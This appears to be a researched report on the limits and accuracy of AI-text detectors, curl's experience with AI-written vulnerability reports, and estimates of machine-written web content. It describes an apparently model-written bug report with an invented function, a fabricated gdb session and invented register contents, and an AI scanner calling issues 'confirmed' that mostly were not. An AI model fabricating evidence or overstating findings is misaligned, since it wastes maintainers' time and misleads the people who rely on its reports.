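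AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV² ÷ 2

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one, so random guessing gets 0.5. If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI-written and human-written text is 0.5, the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.875. If TV is 0.1, the maximum is 0.595, which is of little use for judging whether an individual author used AI.

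Chakraborty and colleagues didn't dispute the mathematics, but replied that the limit applies to a single text and that small differences add up over many texts from the same source. If a detector judges a single page correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over 15 independent pages is right about 79% of the time, and over 101 pages about 98%. Detection needs more samples as machine text gets closer to human text, but it becomes impossible only if the two are identical.

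A system by He and Govindan runs Binoculars on 15 pages from a website and judges the site by the spread of the scores. When they trained it with a single page from each site, in nine out of ten trials it missed up to 15.2% of the machine-written sites and wrongly flagged up to 0.70% of the human ones. With 15 pages, those figures fell to 1.5% and 0.12%.

The reply is less helpful to someone who has only one short answer from a new account. It also assumes that all the samples have the same kind of author, which isn't true of a blog where an engineer writes some posts and generates others. Finally, it describes what a good enough detector could achieve, so it doesn't guarantee that any existing detector will keep up.

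The limit also doesn't show that models are about to become undetectable. That would require TV to fall close to 0, and developers train chatbots to give clear, helpful answers, not to reproduce the full range of human writing. Hans and colleagues take the success of detectors as evidence that models still imitate people imperfectly. Geng and Poibeau expect the gap between model and human writing to narrow without closing completely. They attribute the disagreement among researchers mainly to different assumptions about how much people edit the text.

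### What happened with 2026 models

He and Govindan developed their system in mid-2025 and tested it on sites they had made with an AI website builder from the web-hosting company Wix. It detected nearly all of them. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the researchers made 67 new sites, and the system detected none of them. The score of a typical page had risen from 0.86 to 0.97, well within the human range.

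Wix doesn't reveal which models it uses, so He and Govindan also made seven test sites with each of nine models from 2026. To do this, they replaced the main text of old web pages with newly generated text on the same subject.

| Source of the text | Machine-written sites missed |
|---|---|
| Wix builder, April 2025 | up to 2.2% |
| Wix builder, September 2026 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 | 100% |
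| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | up to 86% |
| MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 | up to 0–29%, depending on the model |

With seven sites per model the percentages are rough, but Binoculars clearly works poorly on the newest models. It judges text by what two models from 2023 would predict, and the newest models no longer write that way. Averaging over more pages can't solve this, because nearly every page scores as human. L2D, the best alternative He and Govindan tried, still missed up to 43% of the new Wix sites.

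Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 texts that He and Govindan gave it, which were 660 of the new Wix blog posts and 660 web pages from 2014. Even with the best single cutoff, Binoculars would have misclassified at least 37.5% of them. So the new posts still differ measurably from human writing, but the older Binoculars score no longer captures the difference.

That accuracy is expensive. The test cost about $100, and He and Govindan estimate that checking 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost over $100,000, while Binoculars did it for about $300. Pangram's API, which lets other programs use the detector, costs five cents per 100 words, a two- to tenfold increase on the previous version according to The Decoder (2026). At that price, checking a 1,500-word tutorial would cost 75 cents, while a cheap model can write one for 0.4 cents. Chatbots may be a cheaper way to check text. Desai and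 colleagues calculate that GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

### Independent tests of commercial detectors

Outside tests of Pangram deserve more weight than the impressive results its makers publish. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages written by four models. On medium and long passages, Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives. GPTZero and Originality.ai were good but weaker, and the open-source detector RoBERTa performed close to chance. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an organisation choose the highest false positive rate it will accept, then set each detector to meet it. When that maximum was 0.5%, only Pangram kept its sensitivity.

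Epoch AI ran a similar test in June 2026 with newer models. Its 495 human passages came from established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and all dated from before 2022.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plainly prompted AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |

A detector with a false positive rate of 0.6% would still make no errors on 495 passages about one time in 20, so a result of zero errors doesn't establish a rate of zero. If 5% of texts were AI-written, one in ten of that detector's flags would be wrong. The larger samples in Desai and colleagues' study make such a high rate unlikely for Pangram on ordinary English prose, but they don't cover every kind of writing.

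All three detectors missed noticeably more AI text when it imitated a particular author's style, and they had the most trouble with scientific writing. In a study presented at a 2026 security conference, University of Florida researchers found commercial detectors neither effective nor robust, and called them "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts" (University of Florida, 2026). These results are compatible because a detector can be excellent on text that a chatbot produces by default and still be a poor basis for punishing someone.

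A detector's false positive rate also depends on which verdicts people act on. Pangram and GPTZero can both label a text "mixed" as well as "human" or "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Very few were labeled "AI". But when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less certain verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. Pangram's was also much higher when "mixed" labels were included. A moderator who treats "mixed" as proof of AI use is therefore accepting a much higher false positive rate than the one in the headline results.

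### Edited text

Detectors disagree most about text that a person wrote and a model then improved. After He and Govindan had models rewrite the pages of 328 human-written sites, their Binoculars system flagged only one to three of the sites in each trial. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The lower figure in each range is for abstracts from 2013 to 2015, whose originals were certainly written by people.

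Whether a detector is wrong to flag AI-edited text depends on the definition of "AI-written". Desai and colleagues couldn't fairly score Pangram on edited text because their benchmarks count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, while Pangram labels text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing. In one of their benchmark sets, the typical edit changed only 2% of the words. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* reports that even Pangram has a high false positive rate under some definitions, and recommends building and testing detectors for a particular use.

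Light AI editing is also hard to recognise in principle, because most of the author's choices remain. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) used 14 broad measures of style, which missed some obvious traces of editing. "Notably" was 27 times as common in the AI-edited texts as in human ones, and "consequently" 21 times. A detector that checks individual words can pick this up, but a human editor who often uses "consequently" can leave the same trace.

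Professional human editing can also change a detector's result. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after editing. Some detectors gave the edited version a higher AI score, and others gave it a lower one. False positive rates on the same human texts also differed widely between detectors. The study concludes that detectors measure both a text's origin and the quality of its language.

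### Why technical material is awkward

Technical pages often contain little continuous prose, so a detector has few words to work with. In a test cited by He and Govindan, Binoculars missed 4% of AI texts with 256 tokens but 20% of those with 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian and Imas work, says all three commercial detectors in their study lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, and many useful forum answers are that short.

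Menus, lists and repeated notices cause further errors. The system by He and Govindan ignores pages with fewer than 200 tokens, pages that consist mainly of lists or fragments, and pages that mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site. It wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites with these filters and up to 1.7% without them. But only 15% of the pages from 2014 passed all the filters, and a reference page full of options and code would probably fail.

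Because standard wording leaves few choices, two engineers and a model documenting the same function may all write almost identical sentences. In code, the programming language determines most of the punctuation, and conventions determine many of the names. Hans and colleagues didn't test Binoculars on source code, and none of the independent evaluations above used programming tutorials, bug reports or software manuals.

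*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), Pangram's description of that version of its detector, lists instructions, technical manuals, bullet points and dense equations among the texts most likely to produce false positives. The company's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* recommends against screening instruction manuals, mathematics or short lists. Yet *Pangram 3.3* reports a false positive rate of 0.01% on 11,652 pages of documentation for Amazon's cloud services, or about one page, and 0.04% on how-to articles. The Amazon pages are probably long, carefully edited and written in full sentences, so the figures are encouraging for similar documentation but don't show how Pangram would perform on a page of terse installation steps.

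The best independent evidence on highly technical text comes from mathematics. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed passages from papers from before ChatGPT and had 15 models write replacements with the rest of the paper in view. They tested detectors on the LaTeX code used to typeset the papers and on text extracted from PDFs, where many formulas are scrambled. The table shows the share of passages written by five leading models that each detector caught.

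| Detector | Prose, LaTeX | Proofs, LaTeX | Prose, PDF text | Proofs, PDF text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pangram 4, normal settings | 80% | 36% | 69% | 32% |
| Pangram 4, adjusted threshold | 91% | 88% | 87% | 66% |
| Detectors trained on this material | 96% | 94% | 92% | 88% |

All the detector settings except Pangram's normal ones allow one false positive per 1,000 human passages. Pangram 4's makers exclude mathematical prompts from their evaluation, so the proofs were unfamiliar material. Adjusting its threshold more than doubled the share of proofs it caught, so much of its trouble with them came from the threshold. But Huang and colleagues chose the new threshold using the same human passages they tested it on, which inflates the result. Their own detector, SnapJudge, works from pictures of the page, which preserve the formulas. It caught 93%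 of the AI-written prose and 92% of the proofs.

These results suggest that detectors can identify AI-written formal text if they are trained for it. Similar training might work for manuals or bug reports, but a moderator who uses a general detector doesn't know its error rate on these texts.

### False positives against second-language writers

Many people write documentation and forum answers in a second language. They may use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested detectors on essays written for an English-language exam. According to Hans and colleagues, commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of the essays. At that rate, a flag was nearly worthless as evidence against a second-language writer.

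Newer detectors do much better. Pangram flagged none of the 91 essays from Liang and colleagues' study as AI-written, and Emi and Spero had kept those essays out of its training data. GPTZero still flagged 7.7% of them after an update in 2023. Pangram also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English and about five of 5,600 by students at Asian universities. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of the essays that Hans and colleagues collected from a website for English learners, both before and after the grammar was corrected.

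The company that sells Pangram produced most of this evidence, and student essays aren't technical writing. The original 91 essays have been public for years, and Masrour and colleagues warn that developers can easily train a detector on a published benchmark, so a good score on those essays now proves less. *Style as a Confound* found that false positive rates on academic writing still vary widely between detectors, so a low rate for Pangram doesn't mean other detectors have low rates too.

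Text that a person wrote and a model translated is even harder to classify. Pangram 4.1's documentation puts AI translations outside the detector's intended scope, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026). A moderator usually can't tell that a post is a translation, so they may not realize that the detector isn't meant for it. Detectors can also perform poorly in the original language. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Binoculars caught only about 15% of AI text in languages other than English.

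### Detection and correctness

None of these methods checks whether a command works or a reference exists. Some of the features they respond to could mislead a reader about accuracy. Desai and colleagues found that chatbots treated precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas, but an invented version number is just as precise as a real one.

Huang and colleagues rejected the explanation that AI-written proofs were detectable because they contained more errors. Their detectors recognise how models write mathematics, even when it is correct. Similarly, a detector may flag an accurate manual because a model translated it, and pass a guide that a database administrator wrote, even if its restore command overwrites the live data.

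## Vulnerability reports to curl, from invented bugs to real ones

People who receive a report of a security hole have to check whether the hole exists, regardless of who or what wrote the report, because a real hole puts users at risk. The software project curl has handled more than a thousand such reports and now publishes them once they are closed, including the false ones. Its records therefore show in unusual detail what happened as people came to rely on language models to write the reports.

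curl is a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles use it, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that there are about 30 billion installations. He has led the project for almost 30 years and has worked on it full-time since 2019. In 2025, some of his colleagues on its seven-person security team had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

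### How curl handles a report

For most of the period from 2019 to early 2026, people reported security holes in curl through HackerOne, a website that manages such reports for companies and software projects. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl team handles them. Each report starts out private. On average, somebody on the team replies within an hour, and several members then spend hours or days reading the code, running any test program and questioning the reporter. If they agree the hole is real, they rate it LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL and write a fix. They also give it a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and usually publish the details with curl's next release.

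The reporter could then claim a reward, or "bug bounty", ranging from $500 for a LOW vulnerability to $10,000 for a CRITICAL one, according to Brockmeier (2026), *Open source security in spite of AI*, a report on Stenberg's talk at the FOSDEM conference in Brussels.

Most reports to curl's bug bounty programme earned no money. The programme had received 415 reports by January 2024, according to *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (Stenberg, 2024). Of these, 64 (15%) were vulnerabilities and another 77 (19%) were mostly ordinary bugs. The other 66% were neither, and the team could usually dismiss them quickly.

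AI made the bad reports harder to dismiss. On December 28, 2023, a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported that curl wrote past the end of a block of memory. The report was neat, in good English, and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the fault and asked where it was. After several more exchanges, he concluded that it didn't exist and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a model had written the user's replies too.

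In July 2025, Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that every report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week.

### A crash that never happened

On May 4, 2025, a HackerOne user called evilginx sent curl a false report that became Stenberg's standard example. It was titled *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* and laid out as a professional security test. HTTP/3 is a recent version of the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange web pages, and it can carry several streams of data over one connection. The sender claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory by making two streams depend on each other, perhaps allowing an attacker to run code on the victim's computer.

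The evidence included a modified server, a script to launch the attack and a session in gdb, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its memory. The server was supposed to send long runs of the letter A. The person who sent the report then wrote that one of the processor's registers, which are small storage slots, contained `4141414141414141`. Computers store "A" as 41, so this would suggest that the server's data had overwritten something it shouldn't have.

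Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), show what was false in the reports. The table lists his findings alongside the work needed to test each claim.

| Evidence offered | How a maintainer can test it | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty function, `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame` | Search the code of curl and of ngtcp2, the separate library that the name points to | The function doesn't exist |
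| A gdb session that stops in that function | Build curl 8.13.0 with HTTP/3 and repeat the session | The session was made up |
| A crash when two streams depend on each other | Modify the server as described, start it and connect with curl | The crash doesn't happen |
| A register full of As | Inspect the register after a crash | The contents were made up |

Searching for the function is the easiest of these tests and takes minutes. But a reporter who has found a real fault can get a name wrong, so a careful maintainer also looks for similar code. A test run without a crash doesn't rule out a fault either, because some memory faults appear only on certain systems or with certain build settings.

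The text contained warning signs. The sender had put the crash under the heading "Expected Output", as a tutorial would, rather than reporting it as something that had happened. A comment in the server code specified 100 streams, but the loop below it would open only 50. These signs are easy to spot in hindsight, but Stenberg says he wasted "far too much time" on the report.

In a forum post copied to another site, Harry Sintonen argued that such reports may succeed elsewhere because some organisations find it cheaper to pay the bounty than to hire an expert to check them.

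### Questions, bans and public shaming

The invented function led to new rules, according to heise's *cURL maintainer*. In a statement Willison (2025) reposted on May 6, Stenberg announced that everyone reporting a vulnerability would have to say whether they had used AI. Those who had could expect follow-up questions, and the team would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. He said curl had not yet received a valid report made with AI help.

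Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that the disclosure question worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to using AI. Banned users could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation after an invalid report, but this matters little to someone who has just joined. Stenberg published a list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, to embarrass the senders. He thought it had some effect, but not enough.

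The share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg was less sure how much of the rest was AI slop. In July 2025 he estimated that slop made up about 20% of that year's submissions, and in his FOSDEM slides he gave a range of 30% to 70%. The amount was hard to estimate partly because some people hid their use of AI and others wrote equally bad reports without it.

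Some people suggested charging a fee that honest reporters would get back. Stenberg thought this would be hostile to newcomers, and the team would have had to manage international payments and refunds. He wanted to remove the incentive to invent bugs, so curl stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026, as he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). He considered the bounty a success, and it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards.

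curl also moved its reporting to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. That turned out to be a mistake, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*. GitHub had no way to publish invalid reports or label them as slop, and the team couldn't discuss a report there without the reporter seeing. curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

### The return of real bugs

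Reports were soon arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and many more of them were correct. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as in 2024. More of the remaining reports also identified ordinary bugs.

Better reports didn't reduce the curl team's work. Suppose curl received 100 reports over some period in 2025 and 5% described real vulnerabilities. The team would have five vulnerabilities to fix and 95 other reports to rule out. If the number of reports doubled and the rate rose to 15%, the team would have 30 vulnerabilities to fix and 170 other reports to rule out.

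By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that he was spending nearly all his days on them, and that his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time. He announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts.

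Stenberg writes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers felt relieved within days and caught up on other work. When the pause ended, he hadn't heard of any harm from it, though he acknowledged it was too early to know. The first new report came 30 minutes after curl reopened on August 3. In his weekly letter of August 8, 2026, Stenberg counted seven reports that week, one of them a vulnerability, so the backlog he had feared didn't appear. But on several days in October, curl received about ten new reports a day.

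On October 22, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had been practically gone since spring. curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, and every one involved AI to some extent. He no longer called them slop, because they were typically accurate, though far too wordy.

When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon in April whether other projects had seen the same change, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Git, Python, Wireshark and the Linux kernel, said they had. He called the poll unscientific, and projects without the problem had less reason to answer, but it is still good evidence that curl wasn't a special case.

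### Why the reports improved

curl ended its bounty and changed its reporting site twice within about a month, while AI models were also improving. This makes it hard to separate the possible causes, but some of them fit the evidence better than others.

Ending the bounty probably deterred some people who were submitting guesses for money. But Stenberg mentioned AI slop in the new inbox in his weekly letter of February 12, 2026, less than two weeks after the bounty closed. There were fewer reports that month, possibly because people hadn't yet found the new address. Rewards and slop were only weakly linked at other projects too. HackerOne told Stenberg that reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly while curl's soared. At FOSDEM, somebody from a project that had never paid a bounty described a 600% increase in bad reports.

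Better models and tools explain more of the improvement than the end of the bounty does. In early January, before the bounty ended, Stenberg had already posted that AI-written reports had become "less mind-numbingly stupid", though still exhausting. Reports to many projects, including Firefox, also improved at roughly the same time, which a decision by curl can't explain. Current tools can often build a test that triggers the fault, so a reporter can check whether a suspected bug is real before reporting it.

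By October 2025, AI tools could find real faults in curl when specialists used them, even as other people were still sending in many reports of faults invented with chatbots. That month, the team finished checking 809 possible faults found with tools from two security companies, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real problems, which the team fixed, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of October 17. By 2026, specialists were sending many of the reports themselves. Most of the issues waiting in early September came from Aisle, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of September 5, 2026.

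Better tools are therefore the most likely main cause. More skilled reporters probably also contributed, and the end of the bounty probably played a smaller part. The record can't show how many of the 2025 reporters gave up and how many switched to a better model.

### What stayed hard

AI-written reports are still very long, often running to hundreds of lines. They often explain the same thing several times, and their submitters often answer each follow-up question with another essay. Stenberg would like every report to open with a short explanation written by a person. He argues in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that someone who can't write one doesn't yet understand the fault well enough to report it.

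Duplicate reports have become more common because several people run the same tools on the same code. Each report can be long and detailed, so a maintainer has to read far enough into it to recognise the bug.

When one tool stops finding problems, another can still find more. On August 24 Stenberg posted that Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. By the next day Aisle had sent 29 reports, according to its own account of its success, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026).

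The hardest task is telling which bugs are vulnerabilities, meaning faults that an attacker could realistically use to cause harm. A maintainer needs to know how people use the software and what its documentation already warns about. When Mythos scanned curl in May, it reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the team accepted one, rated LOW. Of the other four, three concerned behaviour that curl's documentation describes, and one was an ordinary bug. In June a security engineer working with OpenAI sent 22 issues, and the team treated one as a vulnerability.

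People also find it difficult to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. In April 2026 the team confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was only a bug, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of April 18. In another case, curl could accept the wrong security certificate if a web address began with a dot, as in `https://.example.com/`. The internet's normal naming system doesn't allow such addresses, so an attacker would need unusual control over the victim's setup. The team fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to give it a CVE number. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the CVE catalogue. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June before agreeing with the team.

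Stenberg's October slides, which cover the period to September 2026, describe reports as "often wrong about security" but accurate often enough that the team has to check them. The rate of reports wasn't slowing, and the slop rate remained low. Each report took hours or days to assess, and better ones took longer, but confirmed problems were usually quick to fix. The slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in labour, before any fixes.

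### The October changes and Anthropic's 45 findings

From October 26, curl asked people to submit suspected LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub and kept HackerOne for anything more serious. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explains that this lets more people share the work, though it doesn't reduce it. Outsiders can help judge a report, improve the fix and look for similar mistakes before the release. The change excludes HIGH and CRITICAL vulnerabilities because public reports give attackers more time to use a weakness before users receive the fix. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below HIGH. Reporters might publish a serious vulnerability by mistake, but Stenberg thinks the risk is low because they almost never understate a problem.

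Stenberg also suspected that some contributors were pasting long AI explanations into their pull requests, which are proposed changes to curl's code, because they didn't understand the changes their tools had made. According to his weekly letter of October 24, 2026, the project responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they used AI.

The new system soon had a large test. curl had joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important free software for security holes. On November 5 the service sent curl an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, 44 rated LOW and one MEDIUM. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the curl team judged that five were vulnerabilities, all of them LOW, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have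 introduced the vulnerability it described.

The next table compares these verdicts with earlier reports. Its middle column is approximate because it combines the confirmed rate from April with the average share of bugs for the year up to November.

| Verdict | 415 reports up to January 2024 | Reports in 2026 | Anthropic's 45 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 15% | 15–16% | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 19% | about 43% | 80% |
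| Neither | 66% | about 41% | 9% |

Of Anthropic's 45 findings, 41 identified something that needed fixing, compared with a third of the reports people sent before AI became common. The share that were vulnerabilities was slightly lower than in those earlier reports, but the curl team had also become stricter about what counted as LOW severity, which lowered the confirmed rate and raised the share of bugs.

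Many of the bugs were theoretical, meaning no user had ever run into them. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven bugs were still unresolved on November 18. Stenberg was glad to have the bugs reported but wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

### When every report sounds like AI

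At FOSDEM, Stenberg listed signs that a report was made with AI: an apology for reporting a problem, perfect English, capitalised titles and three bullet points under every paragraph. These were useful warnings in May 2025, because curl had never received a valid report made with AI. But he had cautioned in 2024 that a few such signs shouldn't be enough to dismiss a report, because people with limited English may use a model to describe a real fault.

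Stenberg wrote in October 2026 that AI involvement was still generally easy to recognise from a report's language, length and detail. But all recent reports, right or wrong, involve AI, so recognising it no longer helps a maintainer judge whether a report is true.

A filter that rejected all AI-written reports would have saved the curl team time in early 2025, but in autumn 2026 it would have rejected every report, including one about the worst vulnerability in curl for a long time.

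That report came from Luna Tong of Anthropic, who used OSS Scanner to find the fault. During an upload, a malicious server could make curl keep using a block of memory after releasing it, and could then fill that memory with its own data. In rare conditions, this would let the server run code on the user's computer. Tong supplied a reproducer, a program or script that triggers a fault, packaged so the team could run it in a ready-made environment. The team confirmed the problem within hours on September 15 and rated it HIGH. Stenberg called the report and the reproducer "awesome" in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) and recommended that readers study both.

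A working reproducer is a much better signal of a report's quality than writing style. Making one used to be difficult for reporters, and Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two, but it is still useful because the maintainers can run it and see what happens. The false HTTP/3 report also came with attack code and a description of a crash, so code is not evidence of a real bug until somebody has run it.

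A reproducer doesn't show how serious a fault is. Anthropic's 45 findings also came with reproducers, but the team still had to decide whether an attacker could do any harm with each one.

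## How much of the web and of search results is machine-written

By October 2026, every vulnerability report curl received involved AI. Published estimates for the web as a whole are much lower, but they range from 7% to 50%, mainly because they count different things. All are well below the 90% that Europol, the EU's police agency, predicted in 2022 for online content in 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

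### What each percentage counts

Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, so AI's share of all pages is lower than its share of new ones. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, examined 10,000 English pages from a July 2026 snapshot of the web and found significant signs of AI writing in 10% of them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third.

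Studies also differ in how much AI text a page must contain to be counted. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) counted both AI-written and AI-assisted text on websites new to the Internet Archive, judging each page by its longest paragraph. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a May 2026 study by the marketing agency Graphite, counted an article only if most of its text was AI-written or AI-assisted.

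He and Govindan count whole websites rather than pages, and call a site AI-dominant if its informational prose is mostly machine-generated. Suppose nine people each run a site with ten pages they wrote themselves, and a content farm runs one site with 910 machine-written pages. Then 10% of the sites would be AI-dominant, though 91% of the pages would be machine-written.

| Study | What it counted | When | Share |
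|---|---|---|---|
| He and Govindan | AI-dominant sites, English | First archived 2020 to July 2026 | 7.3% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages with significant signs of AI | July 2026 | 10% |
| He and Govindan | AI-dominant sites, English, new ones only | First archived in early 2026 | 20.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with any AI-generated or AI-edited text, every language | August 2026 | about 24% |
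| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, AI-written or AI-assisted | Mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI | Early 2026 | 49.9% |

Some of these figures are the share of texts that a detector flagged. Others are adjusted for the detector's mistakes, and the adjustment can change the result a great deal.

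### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. A detector's flags include the AI-written texts it catches and the human texts it wrongly accuses. If *b* is the true share of AI-written texts, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, the share it flags, *a*, is:

*a* = *s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)

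Solving for *b* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

*b* = (*a* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 3% flags 5% of a collection. The true share of AI-written pages is then (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. In a collection of 10,000 pages, about 260 would be AI-written. The detector would catch 208 of them and wrongly flag 292 of the other 9,740, for 500 flags in all. More than half the flags would be wrong, and the raw figure of 5% would be almost double the true share.

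The correction can also raise an estimate. If the same detector flagged 30% of the pages, the true share would be about 35%, because it would have missed more machine-written pages than it wrongly flagged human-written ones. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when the true share is below 13% and too low when it is above.

A small error in the false positive rate matters most when AI text is rare. In the first example, if the false positive rate were actually 4% instead of 3%, the estimated share of AI text would fall from 2.6% to 1.3%. The formula also depends on a clear gap between *s* and *f*. If a detector flags human and AI text equally often, its results provide no information about the true share, and the formula divides by zero.

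### One page in four

The most thorough estimate for the whole web comes from Visokay and colleagues. They sampled 5.1 million pages on about 506,000 domains from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. They used 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which made up about 42% of the captured pages.

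They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of the remaining pages contained text that a model had generated or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

They ran every page through Open Pangram, a freely available version of Pangram's detector, and also ran pages containing English through Binoculars. To measure false positives, they used the snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those snapshots and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language, so a single correction for the whole web would have been badly wrong for some pages. They also ran 20,100 of the old pages through the commercial Pangram 4. It flagged two, neither of which Open Pangram had flagged, so Open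 Pangram's flags were very probably false positives.

Their statistical model is based on the same reasoning as the Rogan-Gladen correction, but uses separate error rates for different kinds of page. The final interval also includes the uncertainty about those rates.

The weakest part of the estimate is the detectors' sensitivity. Nobody knows which pages on the live web are AI-written, so Visokay and colleagues had to measure sensitivity on collections of test texts, many of them generated by models from 2023. Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the English AI text in the collections it hadn't trained on. Binoculars was little help on real web pages, where the estimated gap between its sensitivity and false positive rate was close to zero. The 24% figure therefore depends mostly on one detector, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the narrow interval suggests.

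AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to a domain and how important those are, and divided them into six tiers. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier and 27.5% in the least central. The top tier holds a few hundred domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The two lowest tiers consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. They contain 70.5% of the pages and account for nearly four-fifths of the growth since December 2021. The gap between the top and bottom tiers barely changed when the researchers adjusted for language, page length and type of domain.

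English pages also had more AI text, with estimates of 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The second figure is less certain because Open Pangram caught only 36% of the AI text in its non-English tests. The estimate for pages of 300 words or more, which would include most tutorials, was 30.2%, about twice the share for shorter pages. That comparison assumes that the detectors catch AI text equally well at every length, but they usually miss more in short texts, so the real difference may be smaller.

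These percentages are shares of pages, so a page on an obscure blog counts as much as one that a million people open. The sample also leaves out anything behind a login, most of the major social networks, and short posts that stand alone on a page.

### Why Pew's estimate is lower

The Pew study used the same archive and open detector as Visokay and colleagues, at almost the same time. Yet it found AI text on 10% of English pages, while their estimate for English-only pages is 32.8%. The two studies do agree on which types of domain have more AI text.

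| Type of domain | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
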